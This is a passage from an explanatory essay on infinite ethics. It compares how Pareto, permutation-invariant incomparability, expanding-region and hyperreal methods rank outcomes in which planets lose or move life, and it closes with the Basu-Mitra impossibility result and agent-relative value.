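The most natural rule is the Pareto principle, on which one outcome is better overall than another if it is at least as good for every planet and better for some. We can apply it to people instead of planets. Either way, destroying planet 1 makes the universe worse, and destroying every second planet makes it worse still.

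But the Pareto principle conflicts with a strong form of impartiality, on which it doesn't matter which planets have the good lives. Suppose there are also infinitely many barren planets worth 0. The universe then has infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s both before and after the disaster. We can pair each 1 before the disaster with a 1 after it, and each 0 with a 0, with nothing left over. Strong impartiality therefore implies that the universe is equally good before and after, while Pareto implies that it is worse after.

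Most writers keep Pareto and look for a weaker kind of impartiality. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) require only that if outcome X is at least as good as outcome Y, it remains so when we rearrange the planets in the same way in both. Even this condition, together with Pareto, rules out any complete ranking.

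Suppose there are infinitely many red planets and infinitely many blue ones. In outcome R only the red planets have life, and in outcome B only the blue ones do. Swapping each red planet with a blue one turns R into B and B into R. So if R were better than B, B would also have to be better than R, which is impossible. In a complete ranking, they must therefore be equally good.

R− is the same as R except that life on one red planet has been destroyed. Infinitely many red planets still have life, and we can swap those with the blue ones. By the same reasoning as before, R− and B are equally good. So R and R− are equally good, although Pareto implies that R is better.

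Goodman and Lederman respond by accepting that some outcomes are incomparable. To rank two outcomes, they take the difference between them on each planet and add up the differences, using the sum only if it is the same in every order. R is better than R− because the differences are one 1 and infinitely many 0s, which add up to 1 in any order. For R and B, the differences are infinitely many +1s and infinitely many −1s. Their sum depends on the order, so neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good.

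Goodman and Lederman prove that no ranking satisfying Pareto, relabelling and one more axiom compares more pairs of outcomes than theirs does, provided that each outcome contains only finitely many different levels of welfare. Under this additional axiom, if X is at least as good as Y, then averaging each with a third outcome, planet by planet, doesn't reverse the order.

Incomparability creates a problem when choices are made in sequence. Someone who holds that neither R nor B is better may swap R for B, and then B for R−. Each swap seems permissible, but after both, a planet has been lost. Carlsmith raises a similar worry and doubts that any way of avoiding it will be attractive.

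#### Comparing larger and larger regions

Other philosophers use the layout of the universe to compare outcomes. In 1997, Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed starting at some point in space and time, drawing a growing region around it, and comparing how much value each outcome has inside. One outcome is better if, wherever we start, its total eventually exceeds the other's by more than some fixed amount and continues to do so as the region grows. Once the region includes planet 1, the universe without it has 1 less unit of value, however large the region becomes.

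This method can rank R against B if, for example, red planets are three times as common as blue ones in every large region. But it makes distance important in a way that's hard to accept. If someone pulled an endless line of happy, non-interacting planets an inch closer together, every large enough region would contain more happiness than before, and the difference would grow with the size of the region. The method implies that this is an improvement, even if the move also creates a million planets of misery. As Carlsmith points out, nobody on the happy planets would notice the move, but the people on the miserable ones would have good reason to object.

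| Change | Ordinary total | Planet by planet | Growing regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life on one planet ends | no change | worse | worse |
| Life on every second planet ends | no change | worse | worse |
| All planets move closer together | no change | no change | better |
| Life moves from red planets to blue ones | no change | no ranking | depends on the layout |

Comparing outcomes by the value within growing regions can also conflict with what is better for people. Suppose an endless series of people live in a room, one at a time. Each could have 100 very happy years or 1,000 slightly less happy ones. The longer life is better overall for each person, but the room then contains less happiness at every moment. Carlsmith gives priority to what is better for people. Those who give priority to places and times reply that comparing outcomes person by person leaves far too many realistic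 ones unranked.

Relativity creates another problem, because observers moving relative to each other disagree about distances and times, and so about what a region of a given size contains. Wilkinson thinks theories that add up value can overcome this problem.

#### Totals beyond the finite

Perhaps the mistake was to use one symbol, ∞, for every infinite total. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers of different sizes. Each one corresponds to an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and Ord represents an infinite sum by its sequence of running totals. If every planet is worth 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and he calls the number they represent ω. If planet 1 is lost, the running totals become 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which represent the smaller number ω − 1.

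Losing planet 1 reduces the universe's total value by exactly 1, as expected. Doubling the value of every planet would raise the total from ω to 2ω. As a share of all value, the loss of planet 1 is 1/ω, which is smaller than any ordinary positive fraction but greater than zero.

The method depends on keeping each planet in the same place on the list. If we deleted planet 1 and moved every other planet up a place, the running totals would be 1, 2, 3, 4 again, and the loss would seem to disappear. For planets scattered through space, we also need a point to start counting from, and physicists don't think the universe has a special one. The choice of starting point can matter a great deal when infinitely many planets change, though losing a single planet lowers the total by 1 wherever we start.

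Some sums have no definite answer even when the order is fixed. If the planets are worth 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the total is either slightly more than ω/2 or exactly −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice made in setting up the hyperreals. Ord prefers to rely only on claims that are true whichever choice we make. He admits that this ranks outcomes the same way as an older rule, which calls one outcome better if its running total eventually overtakes the other's and stays ahead. His method also measures how much better it is.

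In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, if welfare can take enough different levels, no way of giving each outcome an ordinary number both respects Pareto and keeps the number the same when two generations swap places. Researchers have since asked how far they must weaken Pareto before such numbers become possible. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) considers a rule on which an outcome is better if all but finitely many generations are better off. It finds that numbers can respect this rule and treat generations equally under the same restrictions on welfare levels as for a rule that requires every generation to be better off. But neither rule implies that losing planet 1 is bad, because all the other planets are exactly as they were.

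*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) questions whether we can be completely impartial in an infinite universe. Like Harsanyi, it starts from what is good for each individual. It argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we have to care about some of them more than others. It concludes that, on this approach, value must be fundamentally agent-relative, meaning that different people should have different aims. We could then have good reason to regard the loss of Earth as a disaster, even if someone in a distant galaxy had much less reason to.
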